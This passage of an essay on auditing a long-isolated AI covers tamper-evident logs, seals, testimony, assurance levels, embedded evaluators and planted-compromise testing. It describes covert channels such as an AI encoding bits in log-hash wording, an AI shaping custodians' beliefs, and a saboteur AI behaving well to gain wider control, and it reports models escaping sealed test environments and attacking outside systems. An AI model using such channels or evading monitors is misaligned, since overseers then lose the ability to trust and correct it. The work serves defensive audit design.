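The two cases show that a compromise can last for years or decades without the victims noticing, even when the victims are governments with good reason to look. They don't show how often a clean record hides a compromise, because nobody can count the compromises that are still secret. For the same reason, the custodians can't use these cases to argue that such secrets always come out in the end.

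### When a clean record counts

The sealed building's record would be much better evidence if someone had measured how often the custodians catch a breach, and if neither the AI nor an intruder could affect the alarms. The auditors could then treat the record like a search for hidden behaviour that found nothing. A clean record would lower a 10% suspicion of a breach to about 1.1% if the custodians had a 90% chance of catching one, but only to 8.2% if they had a 20% chance.

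If the custodians' alarms caught all thirty planted breaches, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the share they miss at about 10%. That limit would apply only to breaches like the planted ones and to the alarms in use at the time, so a test from year 20 would not cover an alarm system installed in year 280.

A record with some failures can therefore be more informative than a perfect one. Salako and Zhao found that in some scenarios assessors should be more confident in a system that has failed a few tests than in one that has passed them all, because the failures are evidence that the tests can catch something. If the building's log listed six attempted break-ins that the alarms had stopped, the auditors would know that the alarms worked at least some of the time and that people had been trying to get in. If the alarms stop 90% of attempts, six stopped attempts suggest that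 about 0.7 others succeeded, so the odds that nobody got through are roughly even.

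## Records, seals and successive custodians

The six stopped break-ins count in the alarms' favour only if the custodians recorded them at the time. Someone could have added those entries last year to make the alarms look effective, or removed the record of a seventh break-in that succeeded. Auditors who arrive in year 300 saw nothing of the earlier centuries, so they depend on the records, seals and memories that other people left.

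### A log that shows changes

A laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages is hard to alter without leaving marks. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) pointed out that digital files lack this protection, because anyone who can write to the disk can change an entry without leaving a trace. They proposed using hashes to protect the data itself, whatever medium it is on.

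Suppose the custodians make one log entry a year. They hash the first entry, then hash each later entry together with the hash before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Years later, a forger rewrites the second entry to hide a technician's visit. The hashes in this table are invented and only four characters long:

| Year | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after the forgery | Hash after the forgery |
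|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | Nobody opened the case | 7c1e | Nobody opened the case | 7c1e |
| 90 | Technician opened the case and replaced a disk | 40ab | Nobody opened the case | d953 |
| 91 | Nobody opened the case | e26f | Nobody opened the case | 1b08 |

The entry for year 91 is the same in both versions, but its hash differs because it depends on the hash for year 90. Every later hash differs too.

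A hash chain doesn't stop a forger who controls the whole log, because recomputing all the hashes takes moments. A copy of the latest hash kept outside the building protects all the entries before it. If the custodians had printed "e26f" in a newspaper in year 91, the forger would have to find a false history that produces the same hash or replace the newspaper in every library that kept it. According to NewsBTC's *First instance of blockchain discovered in New York Times circa 1995*, a chain of this kind was already appearing in the New York Times in the mid-1990s.

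In Haber and Stornetta's own version, a service timestamps documents for many customers and includes data from the previous customer's request in each certificate. Someone who doubts a certificate can check it against the next customer's, then the one after that, for as long as they like. A dishonest service would have to fake a chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

They also described a scheme without a central service. The document's hash determines which *k* people on a public list must sign and date it. If a fraction ε of the people on the list would sign a false date, a forger has to try about (1/ε)ᵏ versions of the document before finding one that selects only dishonest signers. If a tenth are dishonest and 20 must sign, that is about 10²⁰ versions. Even if nine tenths are dishonest, requiring 500 signers makes it nearly 10²³. If everyone on the list would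 lie, the forger's first version works, so the founders shouldn't fill the list with the building's own staff.

Publishing a hash also gives the AI a way to send information out of the building if it drafts any part of the log. It can try different wordings until the hash begins with the bits of its message. About a thousand tries are enough to send 10 bits, more than twice what the sixteen-answer gate lets through in a day. The custodians can prevent this by keeping the AI's words out of the log, or limit it by publishing the hash only once a year.

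### Unaltered, true and complete

A log that matches its published hash is almost certainly unaltered since publication, but its entries may have been false from the start. A technician who edited the weights in year 90 would have written "replaced a disk, nothing else", and the hash would still match. Haber and Stornetta claim only that a timestamp is evidence against back-dating. The custodians could also have spent a week agreeing on a false account before timestamping it. A counter on the maintenance door that automatically logs its reading at midnight would leave less time for that.

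Routine stamping can make some lies harder. Haber and Stornetta give the example of a company that stamps all its documents on the day it creates them, so by the time it learns which ones are incriminating, it is too late to change them. Similarly, the custodians of year 90 may not have known that auditors would later compare the power readings with the list of visits. But routine stamping doesn't help against a technician who already knows what to hide, or an AI that has falsified the maintenance readings since its first week.

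The log may also be incomplete. The chain shows whether someone removed an entry, but not whether someone failed to record an event. The founders could have required an entry every day, even if it only said that nobody had opened the case. A missing day would then be obvious, and anyone hiding a visit would have to write a false entry, which a supplier's delivery note might contradict. Even a log that is unaltered, true and complete can't prove that nothing leaked, as in the example of the lamp on the outer wall.

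### Proofs that expire

Haber and Stornetta write in a later abstract, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, that this kind of scheme depends on one-way hash functions and the reliable availability of certain hash values. Libraries can probably keep old newspapers for three hundred years, but hash functions have lasted much less well.

In 1991, Haber and Stornetta cited Ron Rivest's MD4 as a practical hash function that seemed reasonably secure. By 1996, a cryptographer had found an MD4 collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. Its successor MD5, published in 1992, had no known collisions until 2004. SHA-1, from 1995, had none until 2017, when researchers at Google and a Dutch institute released two visibly different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

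To replace an entry that an honest person wrote, a forger needs a second text that matches the existing hash. This is much harder than finding a collision, and still impractical even for MD5. But someone who writes an entry can use a collision to prepare two versions with the same hash, file one, and swap in the other later. The custodians could do this because they write the log themselves.

Haber and Stornetta observed that when a cryptographic function is broken, payments already completed remain valid, but every earlier timestamp comes into question. Their remedy is to stamp the old certificate again with a newer method while the old method is still secure. Nobody could have forged the old certificate at that time, so the new stamp confirms the original date as well as its own.

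*RFC 4998*, a 2007 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, provides a format for periodic renewals of this kind. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an earlier draft by Brandner and Hunter (2004), distinguished two procedures. The simple one adds a new timestamp to the previous one and doesn't require the original documents. If the function that hashed the documents is weakening, the custodians need the more complex procedure, which hashes the documents again. They can't do that for a log whose text has been lost, even if they still have all its hashes.

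A missed renewal can't be fixed later. Once anyone can forge the old certificates, a new stamp shows only that a certificate existed on the day it was stamped, so a genuine certificate from year 90 and a forgery from year 110 would both pass.

If the custodians renew every fifteen years, they need 20 renewals in three centuries. With a 1% chance of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure is

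1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Two organisations could each maintain a chain for the same log. If their failures are independent, the chance that both chains break is only about 3%. But both chains would fail together if they used the same hash function and somebody secretly broke it. The custodians wouldn't know they had missed the deadline, so the 1% could be far too low.

A large enough quantum computer would break the digital signatures in most common use, on which many timestamps rely. In August 2024, NIST published its first general-purpose standards for signatures designed to resist such computers, and a draft plan from that November would disallow the vulnerable kinds after 2035. Anyone whose records depend on the older signatures has to renew them before a quantum computer can break them. A published hash chain is less exposed because, as Haber and Stornetta note, linking documents fixes their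 order without signatures, and quantum computers are expected to weaken good hash functions rather than break them.

### Seals that people can open and close

The founders could also have put a seal on the case. A seal is supposed to show that someone has been in, though it doesn't keep anyone out. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years testing whether seals reveal entry. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, an early study by Johnston and Garcia, reports that they learned to defeat all 94 of the seals they examined, which means opening a seal and resealing the container without being detected.

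Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, extended this work to 244 seals, some of them electronic and some for nuclear use. They could defeat every one with readily available tools. The fastest attack on each seal took one practised person, working alone, 1.4 minutes on average, with a median of 43 seconds. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added only 0.3 seconds to the attack on average.

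These results come partly from how people use seals. Johnston and colleagues found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, mostly changes in how people install and inspect the seal. For another 27%, countermeasures were feasible but harder or more expensive. Good inspectors may still catch fewer than 60% of intruders, because an intruder can choose an attack they aren't looking for. In the sealed building, the intruder may be the inspector, so an undamaged seal is weak evidence.

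Johnston and colleagues think ordinary seals are flawed because they have to store the evidence of tampering until somebody inspects them, and an intruder can hide or erase it in the meantime. They built "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret code from the start and erase it as soon as they detect an opening. An intruder then has no evidence to hide and would have to supply the missing code. The chance of guessing it was 1 in 25 for one cheap prototype and 1 in 169 for another. Supervisors can also keep the code from the inspector until the inspection, so that the inspector can't report a check that never took place. That would be useful over centuries of routine inspections, when inspectors may be tempted to skip some.

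But the team was describing its own prototypes, and those odds cover only guessing the code. The prototypes also need batteries, and Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish a failed battery from tampering. If each battery lasts five years, the custodians must reset the seal about sixty times in three centuries, and someone must keep a new code secret each time.

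### Continuity of knowledge

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, use seals to check that a container still holds the material they last measured, without measuring it again on every visit. They call this continuity of knowledge. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains that seals and cameras often cover the periods when no inspector is present. If the material is difficult to measure again, inspectors normally use two such devices. They have to examine the container and the way the seal is attached as well as the seal itself. By the IAEA's count, they verified about 27,900 seals in 2021.

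Confidence in this knowledge can decline gradually. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions* (2014) lists factors that affect it, including the time since the last measurement, the surveillance since then, and knowledge of how the equipment can fail. Crisis Group quotes the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, telling the agency's board that its confidence about Iran "had been declining over time" while Iran did not give the agency access to the monitoring equipment.

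When the IAEA finds a broken seal, its inspectors measure the material again to find out whether someone has taken any, since the seal may have broken by accident or in an emergency. This works only if the material is available and its present state shows whether any is missing.

Iran is an example of each problem. In June 2022, it removed the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear agreement. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, among other things, and will not be able to restore it. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. It then lost continuity of knowledge about the enriched uranium too, including an estimated 440.9 kilograms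 enriched up to 60%. The IAEA called for urgent action on that loss but did not describe it as permanent, since inspectors could still measure the uranium if they got access.

They had not got it by November 2026. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the IAEA did not know the exact location of one plant, which Iran had declared the day before the bombing began. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the IAEA's formal position that it "is not able to conclude" that nobody has diverted declared material, which is different from concluding that somebody has.

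Suppose a war forced the custodians to leave the sealed building for eight months in year 150. When they returned, they could check the AI's weights against the number the founders recorded, but they couldn't rule out a change that someone had made and undone while they were away. Honest custodians would log those months as unknown, and the seals would provide no evidence for the AI's claim that it stayed uncompromised during that time.

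If war, disease or bankruptcy has a 1 in 200 chance of interrupting custody each year, the chance of going 300 years without such a gap is only 22%. The IAEA made its first inspection in 1962, so its experience covers little more than a fifth of that time.

### Testimony handed down

The custodians can still say what their predecessors told them. In 1699, the Scottish mathematician John Craig tried to calculate how quickly such testimony loses its value. He assumed that doubt increases with the number of people who pass a report on and with the time since the event. He calculated that belief in the story of Christ would have died out by about 800 if people had passed it on only by word of mouth, but that the written accounts would sustain it until about 3150. Craig could not measure the rates of doubt he used, so the dates mean little, but he was probably right that written testimony keeps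 its value longer than oral testimony.

Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a simpler calculation in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). If a fact passes down a chain of twenty witnesses, each reliable nine times in ten, the chance that it comes through intact is 0.9²⁰, or less than one in eight. He compared this to looking at an object through more and more panes of glass.

If each generation of custodians serves for 25 years, there have been twelve of them. If each passes the record on faithfully with probability 0.98, the chance that all twelve did is

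0.98¹² ≈ 78%

The other 22% is the chance that the report changed on the way, not the chance that it is false. Suppose the auditors think there is a 10% chance of a breach in year 1, and today's custodians say that the first generation looked carefully and found none. Suppose also that whenever a generation garbles the story, the result is reassuring, since custodians would rather hear that all was well. The auditors would then hear the reassuring story 22% of the time even if there had been a breach:

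(0.22 × 0.10) / (0.22 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 0.022 / 0.922 ≈ 2.4%

That is a useful reduction, though direct testimony from a witness who was 98% reliable would have lowered the chance to about 0.2%.

### Separate lines with the same teacher

One objection is that the report need not depend on a single line, because the guards, the technicians and the archivists might each have handed down their own account. If the three lines are independent, the chance that all of them failed is about 1% (0.22³). If all three groups report no breach, the auditors' 10% probability of a breach falls to about 0.1%, lower than with the single direct witness.

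But all three groups may have trained at the same school. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the school's textbook gave a false, reassuring account and that every group repeated it. The three matching accounts then lower the 10% only to about 0.7%, and a hundred more groups from the same school couldn't lower it below about 0.55%.

The auditors can test whether the two lines, guards and technicians, are independent by comparing their mistakes. Scholars compare old manuscripts this way, because two copies that share an unusual error probably have a common source, whereas two accurate copies would agree anyway. Suppose the auditors can check 1,000 details against outside records, such as the year of a roof repair, and the guards and the technicians each get 5% of them wrong. If the two lines were independent, both would be wrong about the same detail only two or three times. If both are wrong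 about thirty, and usually give the same wrong answer, the auditors should count them as little more than one witness.

Passing this test shows independence only on the subjects it covers. For example, the groups might have separate sources for roof repairs but have all learned about the year-90 visit from the same textbook.

### Custodians who learned from the AI

The common source could also be the AI. It has been in the building since the beginning, so new staff are likely to ask it about the building's history. Suppose a trainee in year 130 asks what happened in year 90 and copies the answer into the staff handbook. Later custodians repeat it in good faith, and the auditors mistake it for human testimony when it is only the AI's assurance repeated, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.04.

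The AI may have influenced the custodians without trying to, by being helpful and usually right. If it did try, it had an advantage, because each generation of custodians started with little experience of the AI, while the AI, if it had a lasting memory, could remember which arguments had worked on earlier generations.

Custodians' attitudes could shift even if the AI never changed anyone's mind. Suppose that in each generation, custodians who trust the AI are 10% more likely than sceptics to stay and train their successors, and that trainees adopt their trainers' attitude. Over twelve generations, the ratio of trusting to sceptical staff would grow by a factor of 1.1¹², or about 3.1, so a staff that began evenly divided would end up about 76% trusting. Trusting custodians probably inspect less carefully, so later log entries may deserve less weight than early ones.

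The auditors can look for this influence by tracing each statement about the past to its first appearance in writing. If the AI gave the same account at the terminal a year earlier, the statement probably isn't independent evidence. They could also question people who never use the terminal, such as the guards at the outer door, and list every occasion when the custodians relaxed a rule. Several changes made soon after the AI recommended them, such as dropping an inspection, would be a warning sign even if the AI gave good reasons for them.

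An early handbook is especially useful if the founders wrote it before the AI had answered any questions and published the handbook's hash at the time. The auditors could then compare it with the present account to see which parts came later. If the AI helped to write the first edition, the auditors have no earlier version to compare it with.

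## How an outside audit could be built

The founders' handbook helps the auditors only if someone wrote it and published its hash in year 1. Most of the other useful evidence also has to be prepared early, so a good audit of the sealed AI would start with the founders. Nobody has designed an audit to run for centuries, but people who want to audit AI companies have worked on a related problem.

### Four levels of assurance

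*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors at a higher level see more and take less on trust, so they can be more confident in their conclusions.

| Level | Access | Duration | Example of a permissible conclusion | What the audit can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Questions to several versions of a system, plus a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Any intentional concealment |
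| 2, moderate | Part of the system's internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Months at least | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Long-running concealment, and problems in anything they did not sample |
| 3, high | All models' weights and internals, any document or decision, all relevant staff | Several years | The auditors could see every major training run, and computing records leave no room for a large hidden one | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties |
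| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Continuous | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them | Methods of evasion that the audit's designers did not know about |

Auditors who only question the sealed AI are working at level 1, so they can't rule out that it is hiding something. Reading samples of the logs as well would bring them roughly to level 2, but level 2 misses long-running concealment, such as a compromise that someone has hidden since year 90. At level 3, the auditors have to assume that at least one of them is honest and competent, and that the monitoring run by the custodians in the sealed building works.

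Levels 3 and 4 also depend on auditors watching events as they happen. Auditors who arrive in year 300 can start watching then, but they can examine the earlier centuries only to about level 2 unless the founders arranged for outsiders to watch from the beginning.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that level 3 was at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They estimated, with very high uncertainty, that either would cost several million dollars a year. At $5 million a year, three centuries of auditing would cost $1.5 billion.

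They also want audit findings to expire. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the version of the model, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changed. For the sealed AI, the conditions might include the founders' weights and the current processors and alarm system. When the custodians replaced the alarms in year 280, the certificate would lapse until someone had tested the new ones, though it would still be evidence about year 279.

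### Outside evaluators since January 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Six technology companies also signed a voluntary White House accord, which, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

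Anthropic's arrangement is the more open of the two. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

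OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Altman had promised "employee-like access". But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a researcher complains that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects the access to deepen.

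Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length, and they include four claims to test. One is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which is a denial about the past, much like the sealed AI's. That denial depends heavily on another of the claims, that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

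Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If the sealed building had the same rule, a guard could tell the auditors about a visit in year 290, and the custodians could keep the visit out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI has declined to confirm something, which would alert readers to the gap.

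Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Cooley (2026), another law firm, adds that auditors must have appropriate expertise and be free of specified conflicts of interest. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own published safety framework and has adequate internal controls, which is different from checking whether anyone has altered a model. The company redacts the report before sending it to the state, and the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full version. The company must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

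Outside reviewers sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. In another review, METR had to ask Anthropic to confirm some of the assumptions behind its assessment, and it could not publish the answers at the time. None of these arrangements seems to reach level 3. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest, but it excludes the architecture and is still new, while level 3 takes years.

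### Copies in unfriendly hands

The founders first store the baseline outside the building, along with the software that runs the AI. They give a full copy to each of five holders and the hash to as many people as will take it.

The holders of the baseline copies should want different things. Suppose the AI rations water between a town upstream and a town downstream. If the AI began to favour the upstream town, that town might alter its copy to hide the change, but the downstream town would want to keep its copy intact. Two holders that both depend on the custodians for money would be a worse choice. AI companies face the same issue with auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

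If each of the five copies independently has a 50% chance of surviving three centuries, the chance that at least one survives is about 97%. One is enough if the auditors also have the hash, because they can use it to check that the copy is genuine. Without the hash, they would have to compare copies and would need at least three, so that two genuine copies could outnumber a forged one. The chance that at least three survive is only 50%.

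If the founders isolated the AI because they distrusted it, giving out copies is dangerous, since any holder could run one. They could encrypt the copies and split the key, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. With five shares, any three holders can reconstruct the key together, while two learn nothing about it. But at least three shares have to survive, so the chance of recovering the baseline falls from 97% to 50%. The founders could raise that chance by requiring holders to pass their shares to successors, or by lowering the number of shares needed to two, which makes collusion easier.

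In year 300, the auditors recover a sealed copy, check its hash on their own machine, and compare it with the weights in the building. They then rerun old questions on it to see whether it gives the recorded answers. To look for drift, they can also put new questions to both the sealed copy and the running AI. The judges shouldn't know which system gave which answer. If they find the sealed copy's answer closer to the founders' written rules in 60 of 100 pairs, the running AI has probably drifted, since coin tosses would give a result that high less than 3% of the time.

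### Visits that nobody expects

Regular inspections might have caught a technician who altered the weights in year 90 and later restored them. But a technician who knew the dates could have avoided detection by restoring the weights the night before each visit. Brundage and colleagues include unannounced inspections at level 4.

Suppose inspectors visit on random days, with probability *q* each day, and always notice altered weights. They then catch a change that lasts *L* days with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴸ.

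| Average number of visits a year | Change lasting a week | Change lasting 30 days | Change lasting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% | 63% |
| 12 | 21% | 63% | almost 100% |

The inspectors have to choose the days themselves, for example by throwing dice, and keep them secret from both the custodians and the AI. They also have to get in quickly, because a disk that writes 500 megabytes a second can restore a 200-gigabyte file of weights in under seven minutes. A short delay at the outer door could be enough to hide the change, so the inspectors should record how long they waited. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and inspectors should probably treat an unexplained half-hour delay the same way.

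Inspection visits that begin in year 300 can't verify what happened before then. If the visits began in year 1, later auditors would still need evidence that they took place. The inspectors could provide it by keeping their own records outside the building.

### Two teams with nothing in common

A single audit team can make an unnoticed mistake or take a bribe. For level 4, Brundage and colleagues call for several teams with "no shared dependencies". For the sealed AI, each team would bring its own computers and hash program, and no team would see another's findings until all had submitted their reports.

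The teams also shouldn't use the same AI model to read the logs. Three centuries of records are too much for people to read in full, and auditors already face this problem with much shorter records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. The researchers themselves said the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If two teams use the same model, both will probably miss the same things.

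Independent teams can also estimate how much they have both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the first team finds 12 suspicious entries in the logs and the second finds 10, with 8 on both lists. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12, so it seems to find about two thirds of what is there. Its 10 entries then suggest a total of

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together the teams found 14 entries, so about one is missing. If only 2 entries had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 60, and the auditors would know that most were still missing.

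The estimate is too low if the teams tend to miss the same things. Two teams that used the same model to read the logs would produce very similar lists, which would make it look as if they had found nearly everything.

### Planting compromises and counting the finds

A more direct way to measure what auditors miss is to plant compromises for them to find. A separate group could make 40 test copies of the AI and plant a harmless compromise in 30 of them. One copy might give the wrong depth for an imaginary lake whenever the question contains a certain phrase. Another might vary its pauses to transmit a meaningless number. The auditors don't know how many copies are compromised. The ten clean copies show how often the auditors raise a false alarm.

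The planters use copies of the AI because a compromise planted in the real one would make its claim false. If they forgot to remove it, or if the only person who knew about it died, the building would have a real backdoor.

Suppose the auditors find all 30. The exact version of the rule of three then gives the 95% upper limit on the share of such compromises that they miss:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

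If they miss one of the 30, the limit rises to about 15%, and if they miss two, to about 20%. To lower the limit to 1%, they would have to find 299 out of 299.

Finding all 30 would be far better than current results. An auditor that matched the best tool in AuditBench, which succeeded 58% of the time, would find about 17.

If the auditors then search the real AI and find nothing, their estimate of the chance that it is compromised falls from 10% to about 1%, assuming that they miss 9.5% of compromises and never raise false alarms. The ten clean copies aren't enough to establish that they never raise false alarms, because even if the auditors correctly pass all ten, the 95% upper limit on their false-alarm rate is 26%.

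A bigger difficulty is that the 9.5% applies only to compromises like the planted ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the settings in which researchers test a model. Suppose four fifths of the compromises that the auditors worry about resemble the planted ones, and the auditors would miss all the others. They would then miss 0.8 × 0.095 + 0.2, or about 28%, of these compromises, and a clean search would lower the 10% only to about 3%.

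The planters can cover more kinds of compromise, but the result for each kind is then less precise. If they divide the 30 equally among altered weights, hidden channels and falsified records, and the auditors find them all, the upper limit for each kind is 26%. The planters should also know the auditors' methods and try to defeat them, as a real attacker would.

Some features of the real case are hard to reproduce in a test. A compromise planted last month hasn't been followed by two centuries of notes and repairs. The people who plant it could have the test copy answer thousands of questions before handing it over, but they can't simulate ten generations of custodians.

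### Multiplying the evidence

The auditors now have several results to combine. Suppose two checks for tampering each miss 10% of compromises and never raise a false alarm. A clean result from either has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.10, or 10. If the checks are independent given the state of the AI, the ratios multiply:

9 × 10 × 10 = 900

The odds that the AI is intact rise from 9:1 to 900:1, so the chance that it is compromised falls from 10% to about 0.11%.

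Now suppose that both teams compiled their tools with the same compromised compiler, which makes both checks miss the same 5% of compromises. Each check still misses 10% in total, so a trial of either one alone would look the same as before. That means each misses about 5.3% of the remaining compromises, and there the two are independent. The chance that both miss a compromise is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

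The combined likelihood ratio is about 19 instead of 100. The first clean result still has a ratio of 10, but the second adds a factor of only 1.9, because more than half of the compromises that got past the first check also get past the second. Further checks with the same weakness add almost nothing:

| Number of clean checks | Chance of compromise if independent | Chance of compromise with the shared weakness |
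|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.58% |
| 5 | 0.0001% | 0.55% |

An auditor who multiplied five ratios of 10 would report a chance of about one in a million, when the true figure was about one in 180.

Planted compromises can expose such a weakness if both teams search the same copies. With 300 planted compromises, each team would miss about 30. Both teams would miss about 3 of them if the teams were independent, but about 16 if they shared the weakness. However, whoever plants the compromises would need to include some that exploit the weakness, which is difficult if nobody suspects the compiler.

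The auditors also shouldn't multiply ratios from checks on different parts of the claim. Ten more checks of the weights, for example, would not change the chance of a leak through the power supply.

### Letting the auditors in

Each inspection slightly weakens the AI's isolation, because inspectors bring in equipment and questions and leave with whatever they remember. If each visit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a breach, annual visits carry a 3% chance of at least one breach over three centuries, and monthly visits carry a 30% chance. Monthly visits would catch many more of the changes that technicians make and later reverse, but they might cause more breaches than they catch.

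Testing can also give the AI a way out. As Tom's Guide reports, Anthropic's models reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests in supposedly sealed environments and got into outside organisations' systems. The auditors have at least five options:

| Option | What can get in | What can get out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work inside with the building's equipment | Questions | What the auditors remember and write down | Someone may have altered the equipment |
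| Bring equipment in and leave it there | Questions, and anything hidden in the equipment | What the auditors remember and write down | New equipment for every visit |
| Take a copy of the AI out | Almost nothing | The whole AI | Anyone who steals the copy has the AI |
| Install a device that reports only whether the weights match | Nothing after installation | One bit per check | The auditors can't investigate a mismatch |
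| Don't inspect | Nothing | Nothing | A breach could last for centuries |

The best choice depends on why the AI is isolated. If the founders wanted to keep interference out, taking out a copy is fairly safe. If they feared what the AI might do or say, the matching device is safer because it releases so little information. Twelve one-bit reports a year for three centuries come to 3,600 bits, or 450 bytes.

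If the weights match the hash, a copy taken out of isolation reveals nothing that the holders of the baseline don't already have, but it also gives the auditors nothing new to study. If the weights don't match, the auditors will want to study them, but the file may contain a message that somebody hid there, so they should probably study it inside the isolated site.

AI companies have a milder version of this problem and partly solve it by compartmentalising information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the strictest keeping information inside a small group. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic also fears leaks because evaluators may work for other companies, so it withholds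 its models' architecture from them. The sealed AI's auditors couldn't accept that restriction, since they would need the architecture to run the founders' copy.

A protected computing environment could let auditors run tests without seeing the weights, and keep the company from seeing the tests. Brundage and colleagues cite a trial of this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it has so far involved only small systems not used in production.

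### Restoring the AI instead

The auditors may not need to know whether the claim is true. If they want an AI that people can rely on from now on, they can switch off the present one and install the founders' copy on new hardware. Whatever a technician did to the old machine in year 90 would no longer matter for future advice, provided the copy is genuine and the new hardware is sound.

Restoring the AI would not undo past leaks or bad advice, or remove a backdoor from before the isolation. The auditors should keep the old machine switched off and sealed rather than wipe it, because it may hold the only evidence of what happened.

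The main loss from restoring the AI is everything it has learned since year 1, including what it knows about thirty droughts and the crop disease that appeared in year 210. If that knowledge was good, losing it could harm people more than a small risk of tampering would have.

The auditors could give some of that knowledge back by treating the old AI's notes as the claims of an unreliable witness. They might check a note about the reservoir against old water levels, then write the result in their own words, in case the original wording contains a trigger. If the AI left 100,000 notes and the auditors checked 20 a day, checking them all would take almost fourteen years, so they would have to start with the notes that matter most. They would probably never recover the AI's judgement about questions that have no outside record.

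Another option is to keep the present AI but rely on it only where a false claim would do limited harm. Let *p* be the chance that it is compromised, *B* the benefit of relying on it if it is intact, and *H* the harm of doing so if it isn't. Relying on it is worthwhile on average if

(1 − p)B > pH

or, rearranged, if H / B is less than (1 − p) / p, which is just the odds that the AI is intact. With two clean checks that share a weakness, those odds were 171 to 1. The auditors could then let the AI advise on something like the repair of village pumps, where bad advice might cost twenty times what good advice saves. They shouldn't let it control the seed reserve if a mistake there could do a thousand times more harm than good advice would do good.

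This rule works best for advice that people can check before much harm is done. If the AI says a pipe is leaking under the market square, they can dig and look. Years of good advice about pipes would justify relying on the AI more for pipes, but not for the seed reserve, because a saboteur might behave well on small matters to gain control of larger ones.
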